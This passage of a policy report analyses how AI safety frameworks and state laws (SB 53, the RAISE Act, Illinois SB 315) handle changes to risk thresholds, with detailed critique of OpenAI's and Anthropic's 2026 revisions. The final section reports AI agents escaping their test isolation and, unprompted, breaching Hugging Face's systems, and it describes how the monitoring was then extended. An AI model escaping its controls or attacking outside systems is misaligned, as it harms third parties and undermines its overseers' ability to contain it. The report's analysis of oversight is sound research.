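The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). Raising a capability threshold seems to qualify, because thresholds are one of the ten subjects and a higher one can change which models need safeguards. OpenAI's decision to make fine-tuned testing conditional is harder to classify, because it left the thresholds unchanged but could affect whether a model appears to reach them. The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and outsiders may never hear of a change it considers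 minor.

The 30-day period also allows a large developer to release a model under a changed framework before explaining the change. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. The developer could change a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March, and explain the change at the end of the month. The transparency report would be on time, but its readers might not yet know that the threshold had changed. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised in its own policy since 2023 to publish changes before they take effect.

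Developers also decide when a revised model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, since the framework must describe how they make that judgement.

#### Misleading statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

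The word "misleading" matters for revised definitions because a claim can be literally true and still mislead. In the invented example from the start of this report, a developer that had measured 0.11 added attacks could narrow its threat model to novices and announce 0.01. If it omitted the skilled teams, a regulator could argue that readers would mistake the smaller figure for the whole risk. The developer might answer that its statement was reasonable because its published framework defined attackers as novices.

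The ban on misleading claims depends on the legal definition of catastrophe, so it may not cover claims about persuasion or about attacks too small to meet that definition.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. Readers would therefore know that something is missing, but would not learn whether a redacted passage had changed since the previous version.

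Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer could therefore revise its assumptions about internal use in a document that the public cannot request.

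California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. It would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

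### New York and Illinois

New York first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced the text with one much closer to California's SB 53. The statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's version repeats a sentence of SB 53 almost word for word. The final law uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue to define large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

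*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office will be able to make rules under the Act. The office could give developers more guidance than California's statute does, for instance on when a change is serious enough to need an explanation.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from one addition in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, the first such requirement in the United States. They must also update their frameworks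 annually, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit provisions start separately, according to Wilson Sonsini.

An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders usually cannot check, but it is less suited to judging whether the framework required enough. If a developer removes skilled teams from its threat model in March and tests only for novices until December, it can comply all year with whichever version is in force. The auditor would discover that the safety claim now covers less only by comparing the February and March versions and asking why the developer removed the teams.

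It is too early to judge how strictly authorities will enforce the duties to explain changes. California's law has applied only since January 2026 and the Commission's enforcement powers only since August, while New York's and Illinois' laws are not yet in force. Federal policy could also hinder enforcement of the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that New York's and California's could be prime targets.

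### One document for several laws

A developer can try to meet the EU and Californian rules with a single framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one might look like. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the EU Code, then added SB 53 as a source in November. The November version has new sections for a changelog and for reports on internal use.

METR also added a key that shows whether each passage comes from the EU Code, SB 53 or neither. If a developer kept such a key in its own framework, readers could tell whether a deleted sentence had met a legal duty or made a voluntary promise. The example text goes further than the laws in places. For instance, it proposes light tests each time a model's effective computing power doubles, a rule that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework that April.

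In November, METR wrote that it did not believe the example text was state-of-the-art safety practice or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy its structure and still choose thresholds that are too high.

### OpenAI's legal and voluntary frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework. The new document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

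OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. It says the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
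| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category | Covered, though safeguards focus on biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related hazards in Research Categories | Three tiers, "exploratory" except for self-improvement |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models covered by the Californian or EU rules |

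For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the top tiers of the legal framework closely follow the "Critical" thresholds in the voluntary one. Both also use the tools of 2021 as the baseline for judging how much a model helps novice weapon makers. The two frameworks differ most in the size of the harm and the list of hazards.

#### Where the legal framework is narrower than the law

OpenAI's list of hazards matches the four in the EU Code, so one of its frameworks now includes manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the other. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four hazards, but OpenAI does not yet estimate the probability and severity of manipulation as it does for the other three. The public text contains no level of manipulative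 ability that would trigger a response, though OpenAI may give the AI Office more detail than it publishes.

OpenAI's description of manipulation is also narrower than the Code's. It covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, whereas the Code's also includes the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers". A model that manipulated a single head of government would clearly fit the Code's wording but might not fit OpenAI's.

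Other differences involve only a few words. SB 53 counts serious injuries towards its threshold of 50 people, while OpenAI's example mentions only "fatalities". But OpenAI introduces the example with "including", so its definition could also cover injuries. SB 53 requires an account of catastrophic risk from internal use in general, while OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

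The Code requires an updated Model Report every six months unless the model's capabilities, tendencies or conditions of use have stayed the same. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and will not consider one necessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable could need a new report under the Code but not under OpenAI's six-month review. OpenAI also promises an update if it has reason to think the risks are no longer acceptable, which might cover this case.

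#### Updates and assessments

Several senior staff and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and helps decide which updates are needed. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI promises to record these changes and the reasons for them in a changelog, and to publish them within 30 days.

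OpenAI's promise combines the EU's changelog with California's deadline, which gives the public more than either set of rules expressly requires. But it covers only "material updates", a term OpenAI does not define, whereas the Code calls for a changelog with every update. OpenAI could meet both standards by giving the AI Office a fuller changelog than it publishes.

OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months. The legal department can also consider changes in the law, model capabilities, safeguards and industry standards, as well as incidents at other companies. For the purposes of the EU Code, OpenAI promises a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the framework. It does not promise to publish the assessment or the plan.

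#### When a change to one document leaves the other alone

OpenAI can revise the Preparedness Framework without editing the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it has designated under SB 53. Suppose it raised the voluntary threshold for cyberattacks, so that fewer models counted as "High". The tiers in the designated document would stay the same, and OpenAI could argue that it had made no material modification and did not have to justify the change within 30 days. Yet "below High" in a system card would be a weaker claim than before, because it would cover more capable models.

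Conversely, if California lowered its threshold from 50 people to 20, OpenAI would have to update its legal framework but could keep the threshold of thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework. Readers can therefore tell whether a revision affects a safety claim only if they know which document the claim relies on.

The wording of SB 53 could be used to counter OpenAI's possible argument. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. A regulator could conclude that some changes to the Preparedness Framework are also changes to the legal framework.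 But the law requires a company to publish "a" framework, and OpenAI has clearly identified which document that is.

Even if the regulator lost that argument, the ban on misleading statements would still apply to claims about catastrophic risk made under the voluntary framework. The additional ban on misstating compliance refers to the framework the law requires, so it might not cover a false claim that OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework.

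Anthropic also keeps compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its readers face the same problem. SB 53 gives companies a reason to do this, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law and can face a penalty if it doesn't. A promise in a voluntary policy carries less legal risk, so a company may promise more there, but it can also withdraw that promise more easily.

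## February to September 2026: Anthropic redefines its thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for the second time in February 2026, then revised it four more times by July. In the process, it redefined how much help with novel biological and chemical weapons is too much, and how far AI must speed up AI research before a model needs stronger safeguards. Many of its safety claims depend on these two definitions.

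### Company plans and industry recommendations

In earlier versions of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised safeguards strong enough to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, and implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, splits those promises into two lists for each capability threshold. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second is more demanding and covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic doesn't commit to doing it alone.

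For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that attackers, including well-resourced ones, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons by using a model or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop theft by states.

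Anthropic justifies the split mainly by arguing that the total danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

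In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted rather negatively but became more positive as they studied the text. They worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. But they point out that Anthropic's exception for rivals without similar safeguards had already made the promise conditional, and that the company kept all its existing protections. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it won't keep. They think that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

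Williams and Freund also describe how the old policy could distort Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold might have forced a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Version 3.0 weakens that incentive by reducing the consequences of a crossing. Some incentive remains because Anthropic must still discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and after a crossing it might have to admit that it does not.

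#### Hazards and harms that version 3.0 left out

Anthropic added a threshold for sabotage by its own models, covering systems that could, for example, manipulate how their successors are trained. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all mention of cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to become catastrophic. Cyberattacks had counted towards a threshold in 2023 and had been on a list for further study since 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, calls it "more than a little nuts" to handle cyber risks outside the policy even after Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional cyber abilities. Anthropic still reports cyber tests in its system cards, but no threshold in the policy depends on the results.

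Anthropic also changed the scale of harm it calls catastrophic. In 2023 it defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 3.0 instead uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions such as California's to separate documents. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have met the 2023 definition but might not meet the new one.

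A reader would have trouble finding these changes in Anthropic's summary. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement, which does not mention the removal of nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's policy updates page has redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table comparing the old and new thresholds would have helped more.

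### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports to show how its models' abilities, its threat models and its safeguards fit together. It promised one every three to six months and published the first alongside version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version, requires each report to give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess, and to describe the resulting threat models, including at least those behind the policy's thresholds. None of the earlier versions described in this report required the selection criteria, and Stelling and colleagues had found that most developers never explain why they leave a hazard out.

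For each threat model, Anthropic must also state the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its models add little to what rival models already make possible. In the invented example from the start of this report, a developer following this rule could not publish only the figure of 0.02 attacks that its model adds to its rivals' models. If a comparison with rival models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

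Each report must look back at the previous one, but only at certain subjects. Anthropic has to cover:

- noteworthy changes to its safeguards and departures from them;
- decisions since the last report to use new models inside the company;
- changes to its safety goals and any that it missed.

The list does not include changes to threat models. If one report covered attackers who steal a model with an employee's help and the next left them out, Anthropic would have to describe the attackers each report covered but would not have to point out the change. A reader could find it by comparing the two reports, unless Anthropic had redacted the relevant passage.

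Anthropic sometimes announces such changes in a system card. For Mythos Preview, it had described six pathways by which a model acting on its own might contribute to a catastrophe. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 added two more, undermining research at other AI companies and distorting decisions inside major governments, because Anthropic was releasing this model for general use. Anthropic judged both risks small, partly because it saw no sign that the model had coherent goals of its own. thezvi doubts that reasoning and takes the additions as a reminder that the listed pathways were only ever examples, so the danger could remain even if all of them were ruled out.

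Outside experts can check a report's threat models, but Anthropic requires a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is too heavily redacted for readers to properly assess its conclusions. In February, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the choice of reviewers. Before that change, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic was still largely "grading its own homework".

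### From significant help to replacing a specialist

Anthropic calls its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. It already treats its leading models as having crossed CB-1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the wording of CB-2 from version 3.0, and version 3.3 changed it on 26 May.

| CB-2 | Before 26 May | From 26 May |
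|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help" attackers obtain and use a weapon | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
| Attackers | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team" |
| Scale of harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
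| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if a team could use it to design a weapon and carry the work through to the weapon's release, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and "a small number" of specialists might mean hundreds worldwide. Anthropic offers all these figures as examples, which guide its judgement but do not determine it.

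The 2023 baseline makes the threshold stricter, because Anthropic cannot argue that last year's models had already replaced the specialist. The new scale of harm also makes the threshold stricter, because it now covers a weapon as bad as COVID-19, which it previously did not.

The description of the help makes the threshold harder to reach. In the following invented cases, a team of recent graduates has a 2% chance of success alone and a 20% chance with a world-leading specialist.

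| Invented case | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises the team's chance to 10%; the weapon is far worse than COVID-19 | Crossed, if that increase is "significant" | Not crossed |
| The model raises a team that already has a specialist from 20% to 40%; the weapon is far worse than COVID-19 | Crossed, if that increase is "significant" | Not crossed |
| The model raises the team's chance to 20%; the weapon is about as bad as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |

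The blogger thezvi calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass. The last case is an exception to this, but the first two probably matter more, because a model is likely to give partial help, or to speed up existing experts, before it can stand in for one of the world's best specialists. In most circumstances, then, a model would reach the old threshold first.

Anthropic's definition also assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons, which is disputed. In thezvi's view, many barriers together make success unlikely, and a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. If so, a model could make such weapons much more likely by lowering several barriers other than expertise and still be below CB-2.

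### Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 under both wordings

Anthropic released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, two days after the change. The card shows the old and new wordings side by side. thezvi had not noticed the new wording until he read the card.

Anthropic describes the change differently in the policy and the card. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says that it "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the card, it calls the new wording "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". thezvi accepts that the change is a revision and rejects the claim that it is a clarification, although he can see why someone might prefer the new threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another critique, also considers the change a revision that raises the threshold.

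Anthropic argued in the card that its reasons for finding earlier models below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. This may well be true, but it only covers models that Anthropic had already judged. The critics' concern is that a later model could be below the new threshold but above the old one.

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 by comparing it with Mythos Preview, which it had found did not cross CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Since Opus 4.8 was less capable overall, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it and skipped trials with human participants. Mythos Preview scored higher on most of these tests, such as a set of virology questions (0.574 against 0.470). *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points to two exceptions. In a test of designing DNA fragments that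 get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders, Opus 4.8 scored 0.457 on one of five criteria, against 0.088 for Mythos Preview. Its prediction score for RNA sequences was also slightly higher (0.786 against 0.768). Anthropic discounted both results. They are weak evidence that Opus 4.8 was the more dangerous model, but the critique reasonably argues that a company that has just changed a threshold has a reason to run new tests against it.

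On 9 June, Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That sentence comes close to the wording Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier, under which a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors". Help to well-resourced teams would have counted, since the old text named moderately resourced ones only as an example. Mythos 5 could still have fallen below the old threshold, which required that the help extend to obtaining and using a weapon, and that the weapon threaten far more damage than COVID-19. The June statement does not specify whether Mythos 5 met either condition. The old wording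 might therefore have led to the same verdict, but Anthropic's reasons for its earlier verdicts do not establish this for Mythos 5, which it found much harder to judge.

The timing suggests that Anthropic rewrote the threshold while it was preparing or testing Mythos 5. It may have done so because the test results showed that "significantly help" was too vague to apply, which would be a good reason. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by also reporting whether Mythos 5 crossed the old threshold. thezvi had asked for this in his review of Opus 4.8, though he did not think that model had crossed either threshold.

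The change seems to have affected Anthropic's safety claim more than its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which resembles its plan for a model that has crossed CB-2. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that access to frontier models could accelerate the weapons programmes that several states probably have. Such programmes may already employ specialists, and speeding up specialists' work does not count towards the new threshold. Anthropic was therefore protecting against a danger that its CB-2 claim no longer covered. In the Opus 4.8 card, it had acknowledged that it was uncertain how much a model might speed up attackers who already have expertise.

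The later findings, including the one for Claude Opus 5 in July, follow the new wording. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing rare experts, and gave Claude Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the protections it had used for Opus 5.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside examination of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes how much that finding depends on tests with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could find was the RNA design task in the Opus 4.8 card from May. Tests with people may be better evidence for a threshold about replacing experts, but they are slower and harder for outsiders to repeat. MCNAIR also says Anthropic examines whether models can "meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers as well as replace them, so Anthropic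 may still be collecting the evidence the old threshold would have required.

### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Until February, Anthropic had two thresholds for automated AI research. If a model crossed the lower one, by automating entry-level research, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the danger that the model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

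Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold. A claim that a model is below the remaining threshold rules out less, because the model might still be able to do the work of every junior researcher. Some protection remained because Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports on models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first deciding whether they had crossed the lower threshold. Williams and Freund expect that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but point out that Anthropic no longer promises the case itself.

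Anthropic then changed the remaining threshold twice.

| Version | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | It could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 (2 April) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
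| 3.4 (8 July) | The same, except that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly |

#### The April change

As in 2024, Anthropic counts progress as doubled only if two years' growth happens in one. In its new example, computing power grows 3-fold in a year and better algorithms add another factor of 3, so a normal year brings 9-fold growth and a year of doubled progress brings 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not double progress, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

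On its policy updates page, Anthropic presented the April change as settling that ambiguity. Readers had asked whether "doubling" referred to AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and the company confirmed that it meant progress. It called the update minor and said the policy's substance had not changed significantly. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic also said it did not see a significant change of substance, but added that the new definition "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent".

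A comparison of the texts supports the changelog. The April version widened the threshold so that replacing the research staff would also cross it. Anthropic also required that the faster progress plausibly come from automated research rather than, for instance, from hiring more people. It replaced a fixed historical baseline with an estimate of how fast AI would be advancing without AI's help. The policy page mentions none of these changes.

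The new baseline could have made the April version much easier to cross. By Anthropic's 2024 figures, a doubling meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. If progress without AI's help is now 9-fold, as in the example, 81-fold growth would have been enough. Anthropic doesn't present 9-fold as a measurement, though, and the two figures may not count the same things. The April version would also have been harder for outsiders to check, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

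#### The July change

Under the April baseline, AI could count as doubling the rate of progress even if the field moved no faster than before. Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year, but would now be 3-fold without AI because the easy improvements have run out. If AI restores it to 9-fold, AI has doubled the rate, since two successive 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that this does not cross the threshold. It wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster pace. If AI is only making up for a slowdown, the earlier trend may continue.

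The table compares only the test of speed in the two versions, assuming a record of 9-fold growth before AI contributed significantly. It also assumes that AI caused the increase and that the trend points towards further acceleration.

| Growth expected without AI | Actual growth | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
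| 3-fold | 27-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed |

Anthropic's explanation fits the second row. It fits the third less well, because the model there is still below the threshold even though the trend is no longer constant or slowing. Progress in that row is 1.5 times as fast as the old record (27 is 9 to the power of 1.5) and three times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic also made the last part of the test harder to meet. In April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but since July this has had to seem likely.

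Anthropic originally worried that AI might advance too fast for anyone to assess the risks. That concern supports the July version at least in the second row, where the field has only returned to its old pace. But when AI accounts for half of all progress, it is also doing much of the building and testing of its successors. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that evidence about safety may then be unreliable because AI systems could have manipulated it. That danger depends more on how much of the work AI does than on how fast the field advances. The separate threshold for sabotage and the test about replacing research staff cover some of this danger.

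The July baseline has an advantage over a moving one: AI-driven progress shouldn't raise the required rate for later models, because the baseline uses the fastest rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. This works only if Anthropic correctly judges when AI's contribution became significant. If it sets that date too late, the baseline will include a period that AI had already accelerated, and the required rate will be too high.

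Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under the April definition and reported that the model was well below the company's human engineers and that its abilities were on the expected trend line. METR's test results were consistent with this. The comparison with engineers is good evidence that the model did not meet the first test, about replacing staff. The trend line is weaker evidence that it did not meet the second, because under the April wording AI could have doubled the rate while progress stayed on trend. In July, under the new definition, Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and below the threshold on both tests.

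Anthropic also uses the definition to decide which models are "highly capable". If it has such a model and a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay development or release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with similar models can make that argument, it promises to match their safeguards and to delay until it can do so. The same definition helps determine when a Risk Report needs external review. In the cases shown in the second and third rows of the table, the July change would remove all of these duties unless the model could also replace the research staff.

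### Who approves and sees the changes

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board still approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must still record the differences in the changelog, but it can now publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders less time to object than the 2023 rule did. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its thresholds are sensible.

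Anthropic's employees are another check, since they may notice if the public version of a Risk Report leaves out something important. Anthropic had promised the complete text to all staff with regular security clearance. In Version 3.4, it reduced that guarantee to at least 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. It attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Anthropic also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version, so outside readers will at least know where text is missing.

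## July to November 2026: incidents outside the stated threat models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. OpenAI's safety claims mostly concerned models it was about to release, but this harm came from models it was testing internally. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to more of its research. By the end of September, it had also given a model its highest cyber rating for the first time, published criteria for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and called for written safety arguments before training runs continue.

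### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part. OpenAI has not named the unreleased model and has since deactivated it.

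OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, so the Preparedness Framework required safeguards before its release and large-scale internal use. OpenAI applies the framework to models it plans to release, to internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and to existing models whose abilities or conditions of use change significantly. The framework covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. It therefore uses capability tests to measure danger, and contains little about the danger of running the tests.

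OpenAI had anticipated other parts of the threat. Its 2025 text warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. It also listed a misaligned model among the possible causes of harm. But it did not clearly cover the setting of the attack. Nor did it cover harm on this scale, because a break-in at one company is far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm. A claim to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm could therefore remain true after the attack.

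In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI adds that retrospective tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, its claim about those products was sound, but that did not protect Hugging Face, because the evaluation ran without the full safeguards.

### Which activities OpenAI monitored

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that before the attack the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company considered these the riskiest activities because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor all other tool use by models.

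Ranking models' risk by their access is reliable only if isolation works. A model in a sealed test looks less risky than one with access to the company's code because it is supposed to have nothing sensitive within reach. In July, the agents gained that access themselves.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave another explanation. He said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Both explanations may be true, but they call for different fixes. Monitoring all evaluations would correct a mistake about the setting, but a mistake about capability is harder to correct because OpenAI would have to monitor a model before it knew how capable the model was.

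| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's monitoring covered |
|---|---|
| Before the July attack | Mainly internal deployments of frontier models and frontier RL training |
| 7 August | Also every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluations |
| 18 August | Also all RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Late October | All frontier RL runs and evaluations, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
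| 18 November | All internal deployments that use tools, and most deployment settings overall |

OpenAI's own tests prompted the first change. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the July attack. The attack was a main reason for the second change, which extended coverage to the type of run that had produced it.

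The August rule still left gaps. It applied to models "of Sol capability or higher", so OpenAI had to estimate a model's ability before deciding whether to monitor it, and Pachocki had attributed what happened in July to a wrong estimate. For models at Sol's level, the rule covered only training and evaluations, whereas for Astra it covered any use of tools. One reason to limit monitoring is the extra computing it requires, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of what the monitored models need to run.

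In October OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Since OpenAI had built the system with this incident in mind, the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar incident.

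A new incident is better evidence. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring worked, but the isolation had failed again, two months after the first attack.

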